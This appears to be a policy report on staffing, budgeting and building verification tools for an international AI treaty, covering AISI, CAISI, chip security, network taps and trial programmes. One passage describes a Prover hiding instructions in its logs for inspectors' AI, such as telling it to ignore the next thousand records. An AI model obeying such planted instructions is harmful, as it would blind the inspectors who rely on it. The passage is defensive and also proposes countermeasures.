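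Laboratories can be cheap to staff. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a permanent job in Cheltenham that required eligibility for the highest security clearance. It paid £82,500 a year, less than AISI pays many of its engineers. However, a laboratory also charges for its buildings and administration, and its jobs can be temporary too. One research engineer post at the institute was a 12-month contract paying £45,505 to £51,241.

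Contractors are useful for a defined piece of work, such as trying to break into a prototype, but they become a problem when a government uses them to avoid fixing its recruitment. In 2023 British government cyber security teams had 251 vacancies and 295 contractors, according to a minister's answer published by Church in Parliament (*Bishop of St Albans asks about government cybersecurity roles*, 2025).

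Secondees have the freshest knowledge and the most obvious conflict of interest. American law lets "special government employees" work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs. Mahmood wants the Pentagon to recruit part-time technologists this way to help it adopt AI. That is reasonable for adoption, but few Provers would agree to it for verification, because an engineer could examine a competitor's model one day and go back to building their own company's model the next.

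A British dispute shows how sensitive such ties are, even when no inspection is involved. In 2026 Matt Clifford, who chairs the research funding agency ARIA and used to advise the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company.

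Former company staff raise the same worry to a lesser degree, but a government can hardly do without them. The AI Security Institute advertises that it employs senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A sensible compromise is to let current company employees teach, advise on tools and design practice exercises, but keep them away from other companies' secrets and from any judgement about compliance. Former employees could do all of the work, except that they would not judge their old employer for the first year or two.

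### What AISI did differently

AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), began as the Frontier AI Taskforce. It took its present form at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) said that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and had over 100 technical staff.

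AISI's published size has barely changed since August 2025. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister still put the number of technical experts at "over a hundred" (Narayan, 2026). That figure is imprecise, so AISI may have grown somewhat, but its work has clearly broadened. It now contributes to technical standards and has funded more than 60 outside research teams. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They list research funding among the things AISI should avoid.

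Money is not the main constraint. Mahmood puts Britain's total commitment to AISI at over $330 million, more than ten times what its American counterpart had received. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

AISI pays its technical staff outside the normal civil service scale. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advertisement for an AISI job, lists packages from £65,000 at the lowest technical level to £145,000 at the highest. The highest package consists of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary, which keeps the total cost down.

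At $1.30 to the pound, the top package is worth about $189,000, slightly less than the American limit of $195,200. Pay limits therefore can't explain why AISI has several times as many technical staff as the American centre. On its careers page, AISI stresses other attractions, such as early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and freedom from product deadlines. Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist, argues in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination is important and under-resourced. If early access helps attract staff, the 17 days without it in 2026 threatened AISI's recruitment as well as its testing.

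AISI also got permission to hire faster. British civil servants normally have to win their jobs in a fair and open competition, whereas AI companies often take one week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates civil service hiring and has the legal power to allow exceptions. In 2024 AISI asked it for help, and the two devised a pilot called "Class Approvals". It lets AISI appoint a small number of people without a full competition if the job and the selection process meet agreed conditions, which include technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitors the appointments and publishes the senior ones. It expanded the pilot as AISI's reporting improved, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

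The arrangement is a good model for a verification team, but it has a serious time limit. Ministers can bring in experts without competition for up to two years, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025). The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing on a 24-month appointment. An engineer hired on those terms at the start of a 24-month build would be due to leave when the equipment was ready.

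Suppose each member of a 20-person team serves two years, so that ten leave each year. If each post stays empty for three months and each replacement needs another three months to become useful, the team loses five person-years a year, a quarter of its capacity. If half the team had permanent posts and rarely left, the loss would fall to about an eighth.

One advantage of short terms is that they can bring in people who have just left frontier laboratories and know things about training methods that long-serving officials do not. A team could reserve its fixed-term posts for machine learning specialists and give permanent posts to inspectors, lawyers and hardware engineers, whose knowledge ages more slowly. DSIT has used many people on short terms for AISI, explaining in its *Response* to a question about appointments in 2024 that the civil service did not have the skills it needed.

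### Turnover at the top

AISI's leadership has changed quickly. In March 2025 the AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* listed Oliver Ilott as director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer and three research directors, including Irving and Yarin Gal. By December the director was Adam Beaumont, who wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that he had joined "only a few months ago". In June 2026 AISI was advertising for a chief research officer and, in *Director AISI*, a new director.

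Leung stepped back from full-time work at the end of September because of personal circumstances but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's careers page now describes Irving and Gal as former leaders. AISI had two directors at the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the public *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). At least four of the five people listed in March 2025 had therefore left those posts within 20 months.

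This is weak evidence of how many engineers left, and a change of leader can be healthy. AI companies also lose people constantly. But Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that research depends on trust and institutional knowledge, and that departures interrupt projects and unsettle those who remain. Personal trust may matter even more in verification, because a Chinese official who has spent a year working out inspection rules with one British director would have to start again with the next.

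### The American, European and Chinese bodies

The United States founded its equivalent of AISI in 2024 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. According to Mahmood, it had only 20 to 30 full-time employees as of March 2026 and had received $30 million since it began, with no regular annual funding.

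In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation six jobs, including testing models for national security risks, assessing foreign AI and representing American interests abroad. The White House's AI Action Plan then added 15 tasks, some of which overlap with the first six. Together that is almost one task for each member of staff, and the executive order of June 2026 has since given Washington a bigger role in testing models before release.

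Mahmood's main complaint is that Congress has never established CAISI by law, so a later administration could easily change its mission. Mahmood makes the case in partisan terms, asking Congress to stop future presidents from giving CAISI work on diversity while admitting that CAISI has done none. But the lack of a legal basis is a weakness whoever is in power, because a treaty partner would want to know that the agency checking its models will still exist after the next election. Mahmood proposes funding CAISI at $50 million to $100 million a year, a range that includes the $84 million IFP wants.

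The European Commission's AI Office is more secure, because the AI Act gives the Commission enforcement duties that no single official can cancel. The Commission set up the office in 2024 and reported that it had more than 125 staff in 2025. That number is not comparable with AISI's, because it includes lawyers, economists and policy officials, and the office also promotes the use of AI. Its frontier testers are a much smaller group, and since August 2026 they have had to support the Commission's powers to demand a model's source code.

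China has no single equivalent. Several existing institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. It acts as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, but because it is a network, it has no headcount to compare with AISI's. A foreign government that wanted to run a joint trial would have to find out which member had the engineers and which part of the Chinese state could approve their work, preferably before formal talks began.

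### Who should assess the American tests

CAISI's lack of staff is one reason to look at other American institutions. Liu's October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would bring in federally funded research centres because the NSA director now both sets and applies the standard for the classified cyber tests.

Under the proposal, the Defense Department would name qualified centres as third-party assessors of the evaluation standards. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Federal agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to the US government's programme for approving cloud computing services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials then authorise it.

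The centres could start fairly quickly because they already have technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, which keeps them independent of AI developers. Liu accepts that another assessor adds time and expense but considers both manageable.

How much the delay matters depends on what the centres assess. If they review the standard, the delay comes once for each new version. A three-month review would still be awkward, because at AISI's estimated rate the cyber tasks that models can complete would become 56% longer in that time. The NSA could avoid this by using the new standard provisionally during the review. If the centres also had to check each decision about a model, even a one-week check would use up almost a quarter of the government's 30 days of early access. It would be better to review standards in advance and audit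 a sample of the decisions afterwards.

Independence from companies would not be enough for a treaty. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays them. The assessors might well catch technical errors, but a Chinese official would see one part of the Pentagon checking another. Liu's proposal would make American tests more reliable for Americans, but to persuade a rival, the United States would need to let foreign or jointly appointed experts examine at least part of the method.

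### Can AI tools make up for a small team?

Ordinary office use of AI helps only a little. DSIT reports that 57% of its staff save an hour or more a week with AI tools, compared with 27% across the civil service. If every member of a 20-person verification team saved one hour of a 37-hour week, the team would gain about half of one full-time person's hours.

The gains on particular tasks can be far larger. A DSIT tool called Extract cut the time to process a planning document from two hours to 40 seconds. Verification involves many similar tasks, such as sorting through logs, comparing declarations with power records and writing test code. In 2026, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, which it could not have done without a model to read the suspicious ones.

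But other parts of the job stay slow. Suppose a 12-person team spends 40% of its time on work that AI makes ten times faster and 60% on visits, negotiations and difficult judgements that AI doesn't speed up. The team could do the work of about 19 people. Even an infinitely fast AI would only raise this to 20. AI tools could therefore let a small team monitor many more records, but they won't let a dozen people do the work of a hundred.

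AI tools also bring new weaknesses. The best ones come from the companies that the team has to check, and a company that runs its model on its own servers may be able to see what the inspectors ask. The company could also withdraw the service, or its home government could tell it to. A Verifier also wouldn't want to depend on a Prover's model to decide whether that Prover's records look suspicious.

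Britain's plan for a state biosecurity laboratory shows how large such dependence can become. The government is putting in £100 million, and HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models. This may be a good bargain for a biosecurity laboratory, but a verification team should pay the list price so that no Prover can threaten to withdraw a gift.

Running an open-weight model on the government's own machines would keep the inspectors' questions private. But these models trail the frontier by several months, and the strongest ones in AISI's comparisons were Chinese, which is awkward for a Western team checking China. The team would also need enough secure computing power. Mahmood describes how US Central Command obtained 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work in 2025. The command's chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department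 with that much computing power on classified networks.

Even a trustworthy model can be fooled. Attackers already hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in emails, documents and web pages, and a Prover could hide instructions for the inspectors' AI in its logs, such as an instruction to ignore the next thousand records. The team should have at least two models from different developers read the most important records, and people should check a random sample of those that both models passed.

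### A budget for twenty people

These figures are enough for a rough annual budget for an example team with 14 technical staff: one at AISI's highest level, three at the next, six in the middle and four below them. Another six people cover law, inspection and administration, each paid £58,040, the starting salary for a mid-ranking London official in the AI Security Institute's *Delivery Manager*. The budget excludes diplomats, who stay on the foreign ministry's payroll.

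| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 technical staff | Midpoints of AISI's pay bands | £1,555,000 |
| 6 other staff | £58,040 each | £348,000 |
| Pensions | 28.97% of ordinary salary | £327,000 |
| Payroll tax | Assumed 15% of pay | £285,000 |
| 4 borrowed laboratory specialists | £82,500 each, doubled for overheads | £660,000 |
| One rack of AI chips | $3 million, replaced every three years | £769,000 |
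| 10,000 test runs on commercial models | $12.50 each, as AISI paid for one model | £96,000 |
| Secure offices, vetting, travel and support | Assumed half of staff costs | £1,258,000 |
| **Total** | | **£5.3 million** |

The last row before the total is the least certain. A highly secure building or longer tests could cost far more. The budget also leaves out a neutral data centre, the development of new instruments and the hundreds of inspections a large treaty might require.

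With those limits, the cost is small. The extra £120 million that Britain gave AISI in October 2026 would pay for such a team for more than 22 years. If the government instead paid all 14 technical staff $500,000 each, roughly the industry median for software engineers, salaries would rise by about £3.8 million a year and the total annual cost would exceed £9 million. The government could still afford this, but it would be politically difficult because each of the 14 would earn more than twice as much as AISI's best-paid engineers do now.

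Twenty people could monitor the frontier, advise negotiators and inspect a few sites a year, but they could not enforce a treaty. Britain's first factory inspectorate, set up in 1833, had four inspectors for thousands of mills, which Narayan calls modest and "insufficient to the scale of the challenge". But it gave the government people with firsthand knowledge of mills, and a small AI team could likewise train the larger one that a treaty would need.

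### Signs that a team is in trouble

Staffing problems usually appear before a team fails at its work. The Alan Turing Institute had several. In 2024 a review panel decided that it needed reforms to keep its level of funding. News organisations then reported staff discontent, and the technology secretary allegedly wrote to demand a change of strategy. Its chief executive resigned in 2025, according to Research Live's *Alan Turing Institute CEO to depart*. The institute survived and turned further towards defence and national security, but a body in that position is unlikely to be much help in the first year of a treaty.

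A government could track four numbers for its own team:

- how many technical posts have been empty for more than six months
- how many skills only one person has, such as the ability to check a tamper-proof enclosure
- what share of the staff have contracts that end before the project they are working on
- how many months of funding the team can count on.

The last number strongly affects the others. An agency with one year of guaranteed money can't honestly promise a two-year job or order equipment that takes three years to arrive. CAISI has had no regular annual funding. A government that wants a working verification system in 2029 should fund the team until at least 2030, so that the people who built the system are still there to run it.

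## Building and testing verification tools before they are needed

The technical tools for verification are not ready to deploy, as David (in Somerville) pointed out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). David claims no expertise, but Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, came to much the same view. If governments signed a treaty to pause AI training now, they would probably have to switch data centres off and use inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Working tools would let governments switch the data centres back on for permitted work.

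### How the instruments work

The most direct evidence would come from the AI chips. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software. If that software logs what the chip runs, and the chip signs the log with a secret key that the chip's owner can't read, the Verifier gets a record of what the chip ran. Confidential computing lets two parties give encrypted data to an agreed program on an agreed chip. Both can read the program beforehand, neither sees the other's data, and the chip signs the result.

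Some leading chips already have versions of these features. AISI has piloted confidential computing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group, to run confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips will prove robust. Individual researchers on small budgets have defeated such features on products from leading companies. Chip designers also compete on speed, sometimes at the expense of security, and usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

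A rival would also have to believe that the chips contain nothing else. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

A more drastic version is a chip that won't run work without a licence. This would help against hidden data centres, because chips in an unlisted building would soon become useless. But whoever issues the licences could also switch off a rival's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action. Alternatively, the Prover could issue its own licences through a few known chips that the Verifier watches but can't block.

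With network taps, an analyst can check declared work without having to trust the AI chips. A tap copies a random sample of the data that passes between machines, and the analyst checks whether the declared work would have produced that traffic. Engineers could add some taps to existing clusters. The strongest kind would cover all traffic between individual chips, but it requires changes to proprietary hardware that is sometimes packaged with the chip. A tap is of little use on encrypted traffic unless the Prover shares the key.

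Other sensors measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. The analyst predicts how long a declared job should take on the declared chips and how much power it should use. Undeclared work might make the job run slower than predicted, use more power or produce an unexpected physical pattern.

These measurements are imprecise. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% error could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues would count that as large-scale use if it went on for months. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the error would have to fall to about 1.7% within a year to give the same protection. Baker and colleagues therefore think off-chip methods best suit the early years of an agreement, when a small undeclared fraction of the work matters less. Keeping errors small might also require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor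 per rack would be simpler but less accurate.

The Verifier can check the declarations by re-running random pieces of the declared training or use on chips it trusts and seeing whether the results approximately match. Researchers have worked on versions of this since at least 2021. A Prover might still be able to fabricate results that pass, so the Verifier also needs tests for suspicious code and data.

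Choosing chips for the re-run is also difficult. If the Verifier uses the Prover's type of chip, the re-run is exposed to any hidden flaw in that type. The Verifier could simulate the chip on other hardware, but one expert warned Baker and colleagues that this costs roughly 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself. It is more practical for the Prover to convert its code to run on the Verifier's chips.

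The re-runs need a building that both sides trust. In the design that Baker and colleagues describe, the Verifier supplies and secures the computers so that it can trust them, while the Prover controls the space around them so that its secrets stay inside. The Prover's guards would check departing staff for storage devices, and metal shielding would block radio signals. This neutral data centre is the least mature of the five instruments, and Harack and colleagues still list developing a realistic roadmap towards one as a research task.

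### One check from start to finish

Suppose a foreign company declares that one of its clusters spent the past month answering users' questions with a model that had passed the weapons test. The check below combines Harack and colleagues' scheme with a re-run.

1. Both governments inspect the cluster and then monitor it continuously, so that nobody can rewire it unnoticed.
2. For each record of work, equipment in the cluster produces a cryptographic commitment. This is a short string calculated from the model, the question, the answer and the settings. The Verifier receives only the strings.
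3. Once the strings have arrived, the Verifier chooses a random sample of them. If the Prover knew the sample beforehand, it could falsify everything else.
4. The Prover sends the model and the full records for the sample to the neutral centre in encrypted form. The centre recalculates the strings, and any that do not match count as a failure.
5. The centre's computers put the same questions to the model and compare the new answers with the recorded ones.
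6. The centre runs the Verifier's secret tests on the same model.
7. The centre releases a "pass" or "fail", and its operators erase the data.

A simple commitment has the form

*c* = *H*(*r*, *s*)

where *r* is the record, *s* is a long random number, and *H* is a function that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. The Verifier can't work out *r* from *c*, and the random number stops it from guessing a short record and checking the guess. The Prover can't find a different record that gives the same *c*, so it has to stick to its original story.

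The commitments in step 2 could come from confidential computing on the chips or from new equipment in the network. Harack and colleagues think governments could use both at once, which would give them two independent sources of trust. Confidential computing could start sooner because some chips already support it. The network equipment uses mature technology, but nobody yet knows how hard or expensive it would be at full scale.

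Step 5 is harder than it looks, because re-running the work behind an accurate record may not reproduce it exactly. In the earlier sampling example, a Verifier that checked 3,200 records had a 96% chance of finding a false one if one record in a thousand was false. If re-runs of accurate records also fail to match one time in a thousand, an honest Prover has the same 96% chance of at least one mismatch.

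The parties could instead tolerate a few mismatches. An honest Prover would average about three mismatches in the sample, while one that had falsified 1% of its records would average about 35, so a limit of 15 would separate them almost perfectly. But a Prover that had falsified only one record in a thousand would average about six and would almost always pass. The rate of honest mismatches therefore determines how small a violation the check can detect, and engineers can measure that rate now, without a treaty.

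Step 7 protects large secrets very well. A pass-or-fail verdict carries one bit of information, while a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up eight trillion bits. A Verifier that extracted one bit per verdict, at 1,000 verdicts a year, would need eight billion years to steal the model. Small secrets are less safe, because a single rigged test could reveal whether the developer uses a particular training method. The Prover therefore needs some assurance that the secret tests do what the Verifier claims. Harack and colleagues call techniques for providing this assurance "meta-evaluations", and accept that they may never be perfect.

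The check is also limited to work for which the cluster produced a commitment. The parties would still need taps or sensors to show that the chips did nothing else, and a way to look for undeclared chips.

### What to research, and with whom

Baker and colleagues list eleven open problems in building the technical layers, and Harack and colleagues recommend seven directions for research. The table combines the main items from both lists. Its last column is a rough judgement of whether a government can make progress without a foreign partner.

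| Task | Proposed by | Alone or with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Show from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work | Baker and colleagues | Alone |
| Detect code and data designed to fool a re-run | Baker and colleagues | Alone |
| Predict how fast a declared job should run and how much power it should use | Baker and colleagues | Alone, then with access to the other side's chips |
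| Find out whether confidential computing can resist the most capable attackers | Harack and colleagues | Alone |
| Check training data, code and users' exchanges as well as models | Harack and colleagues | Alone |
| Build network devices that record or commit to traffic | Both | Prototypes alone, final designs with a partner |
| Build power sensors and tamper-proof enclosures | Baker and colleagues | Prototypes alone, final designs with a partner |
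| Inspect data-centre hardware and keep watch on it afterwards | Harack and colleagues | Alone at home, then with a partner |
| Put better security features into leading AI chips | Baker and colleagues | With chip companies |
| Check that a finished chip matches its design | Both | Alone, then with the chip's designer |
| Design movable data centres for armed forces that want to hide their location | Harack and colleagues | Prototype alone, monitoring rules with a partner |
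| Build a neutral data centre | Both | Plans and a mock-up alone, the real one with a partner |

A government can do much of this work without a willing partner. The first five tasks need only a computing cluster, engineers, and people skilled at finding ways to cheat the verification tools. A rival would not accept the results on trust, but they would show which ideas are worth proposing to it.

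Harack and colleagues also recommend joint efforts that a government can begin alone or with a few allies. It can track AI chips and the machines that make them, share information with trusted partners, and give academics and civil society groups from different countries opportunities to discuss verification. They favour repeated prizes for finding faults in the proposals. Baker and colleagues suggest a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and voluntary pilots at AI companies.

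### About fifteen engineers

In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton estimated in August 2026 that only about 15 engineers worldwide were working full time on verification tools, across fewer than a dozen projects. More than 1,300 AI company employees had signed the July letter asking for such tools.

Milton estimated that less than £15 million, and possibly as little as £5 million, had been spent to date on technical research aimed at international coordination. The estimate excludes what chip companies spend on security features for ordinary customers. Even the higher figure is less than an eighth of what two American agencies spent on arms control verification research in 1990 alone.

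Milton runs Amodo, the Sheffield engineering firm that makes verification tools, and openly acknowledges standing to benefit from the public funding the article calls for. This gives Milton a reason to present the field as small and cheap to lead, and the article argues that a £10 million project would put Britain in front. The general picture is probably right, though, because *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also describes a small group of engineers.

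The field has received more funding since then. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid, an American start-up with about fifteen staff, closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November. That is about £10 million, at least two thirds of what Milton thought the whole field had ever spent. But Lucid's commercial product proves where an AI model runs, so only part of the money is likely to help with treaties.

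Both companies have pilots under way. Amodo is building a re-running system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system combines network taps with DiFR, a method for comparing a model's recorded output with a re-run. Amodo's engineers are also working on power analysis, tap design and ways to wipe a computer's memory.

Lucid's testbed uses racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster to test verification methods by attacking them. A government pays for the attack team, which controls the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. This is a good arrangement because a developer that controlled the plan could steer attackers away from the weak spots.

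Amodo's account of the two pilots gives no results. It shows that engineers can install such systems on real hardware, but not that the systems detect cheating. A few racks are also far smaller than a frontier cluster, although they are enough to measure mismatches that occur without cheating or to test whether someone can disguise one kind of work as another.

### A trial programme

A government could take a tool through four stages. The pass marks in the table are examples, and a stricter adequacy standard would need higher ones.

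| Stage | Who runs it | What the tool must show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory test | Its developers | It catches 29 out of 29 planted violations of each type, and raises no false alarm in 3,000 honest runs |
| 2. Independent attack testing | Outsiders with the full design | Developers have fixed every serious weakness, and a second attack within an agreed time and budget fails |
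| 3. Trial in a national data centre | The government and the site's operator | It works through repairs and mixed workloads at a tolerable cost, and a mock foreign inspector learns only the verdict |
| 4. Joint exercise | Two governments | Both reach the same verdict from the same evidence, including on violations that each planted in secret |

The laboratory's test numbers come from simple probability. A tool that catches only 90% of violations would catch 29 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047), so catching all 29 is fairly good evidence that a tool's detection rate is above 90%. A tool that gives one false alarm per thousand honest runs would give none in 3,000 honest runs about 5% of the time. Catching five violations out of five shows very little, even if a laboratory reports it as 100% detection.

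Laboratory results apply only to violations that the developers thought of, so the next step is for outsiders to test the tools. Milton suggests that AISI start by reviewing existing pilots, such as Amodo's, and giving feedback. More ambitiously, AISI could try to disguise training as ordinary use of a model, and vice versa. Testing whether the tools would withstand a hostile state would require people with experience of state-level hacking, such as those at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

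Each test result should be reported with the attackers' budget. Baker and colleagues note that companies rarely offer more than $100,000 for finding even a critical hardware flaw. A state that wanted to hide a forbidden model would spend far more, so a tool that survives a $100,000 attack has passed only a mild test. A second attack is needed after repairs because they can introduce new flaws.

Attack testing should come before the national trial because a weak device in a working data centre could expose real customers. Milton proposes running the trial on Isambard, a British national supercomputer, and in data centres in the government's AI Growth Zones. Work there is messier than in a laboratory because engineers replace broken chips, customers stop jobs halfway, and some of the work has nothing to do with AI. Officials could combine the trial with a mock inspection like those Britain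 held before the chemical weapons treaty.

This stage would also show how large a neutral centre has to be. Re-running 0.1% of the work of a 100,000-chip cluster would take about 100 similar chips running continuously, which is affordable. Re-running 5% would take 5,000 chips, making the centre a large data centre.

The joint exercise tests things that no government can test alone, above all whether a distrustful partner will accept the equipment. Baker and colleagues propose that the Prover scan the devices, take a random sample of them apart and oversee their manufacture. Two governments could try these steps with an open-weight model without risking secrets. An exercise with an ally would find procedural mistakes, but an ally may be too polite to assume bad faith. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was persuasive because the two sides were rivals. Milton wants the first international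 AI experiments to take place in 2027.

The first three stages need no foreign partner. They also have to be repeatable, because the tool should go back to the laboratory for each new generation of chips. If each full round took longer than the time between chip generations, governments would never have a tested tool for the newest hardware. To save time after a minor change, engineers could repeat only the tests it affects.

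### General tools or single-purpose ones

A network tap combined with re-running could support many rules, because it helps establish which model, data and code the chips used. A device that only distinguishes training from running a finished model would not help with a rule about safety tests.

The narrow device, however, is simpler, so a rival can check more of it, and it gathers less information that could leak. Harack and colleagues add that off-chip devices for narrow purposes don't need the most advanced manufacturing. Two governments could have them made in an older type of factory, where they could supervise production together.

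Governments can get some of both by using general hardware that produces narrow reports. Amodo favours structured transparency, in which the parties define a few claims that outsiders can check and the Prover withholds everything else, including model weights and customer data. If the parties later add a claim to a treaty, they need to agree on a new program for the neutral centre but do not have to refit every data centre.

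The drawback of a general tap is that each new program brings a new risk of leaks, and a Prover may fear that the tap will gradually collect more than the Prover first agreed to. A government that expects one rule soon might therefore build a narrow tool for that rule first and develop the general system over a longer period.

### Open designs and secret tests

Under a treaty, a government can't keep the design of its taps secret for long, because no Prover will let a rival attach an unexplained box to its most valuable computers. Developing the taps in secret would prevent a cheat from studying them only until the government disclosed the design, and the other side's experts would then have to start their checks from nothing.

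Baker and colleagues want all parties to use the same simple, open-source designs. Openness also attracts people who look for flaws. One of their experts said that one hardware security laboratory does "90%" of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they are much easier to study and their developers tend to be more willing to make changes.

Some things should stay secret, including part of the Verifier's test questions and any weakness that engineers have not yet repaired. Milton similarly argues that early development can and should be public, but that serious attack testing needs government specialists. But an intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a shared device might rather exploit it than report it, so the agency that attacks a tool should not decide alone who learns the results.

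### When the cryptography has to change

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

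Nobody can tell from the statement whether any verification tool depends on an affected algorithm. But nearly every tool depends on some cryptography, and the discovery came without public warning. Designers therefore need to know how quickly they could replace an algorithm in each part of the system.

| Part | What it uses cryptography for | How to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral data centre | Receiving encrypted data and checking commitments | New software that both sides inspect |
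| Taps and sensors | Signing their readings | An update if the device has spare capacity, otherwise a new device |
| AI chips | Secure boot and signed logs | An update in some cases, otherwise a new chip |
| Stored commitments | Fixing what the Prover declared | New commitments to the same records, made while the old ones are still reliable |

The chips are the biggest worry because, as the US National Security Agency warned in a notice on 2 December, the security foundations built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. NSA (2026) advises buyers to insist on "cryptographic agility", which includes enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. A tap with no spare memory might be slightly cheaper, but if a government had to replace it in every rack, the replacements would cost more than it had saved.

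Moving to the newer standards is sensible but may not be a permanent solution. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that separate Anthropic research had weakened the mathematical case for two of them. The company found no practical way to break either, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Where the equipment allows, a device could sign each reading with two algorithms that rest on different mathematics, so a forger would have to defeat both.

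Data encrypted today also needs protection against future decryption. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can break the encryption. If a Prover sent its model to the neutral centre over a public network, a rival could store the traffic and decrypt it later. Guards could instead carry the model there on an encrypted disk, which is slower but leaves no network traffic to intercept.

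Updates are also risky, because whoever can change a device's software can change what it reports. Both parties should have to approve every update. The part of the device that checks those approvals also relies on cryptography, so it should be in a module that inspectors can remove and replace by hand.

The national trial is a good time to practise replacing a cryptographic algorithm. Officials could declare one unsafe without warning and measure how long engineers take to replace it throughout the site. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and each company controls its own computers. Two governments that both had to approve every change would probably take longer unless they had agreed on the procedure beforehand.

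They would also need to agree on who hears of a flaw first. The two companies promptly told the US government about their discoveries and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. That was reasonable for American companies, but if the flaw had been in seals used to verify a treaty with China, the US would have known the seals were weak while China still relied on them. A treaty could require each government to report such a flaw to a joint technical body within days and to accept extra inspections until engineers had fixed it.
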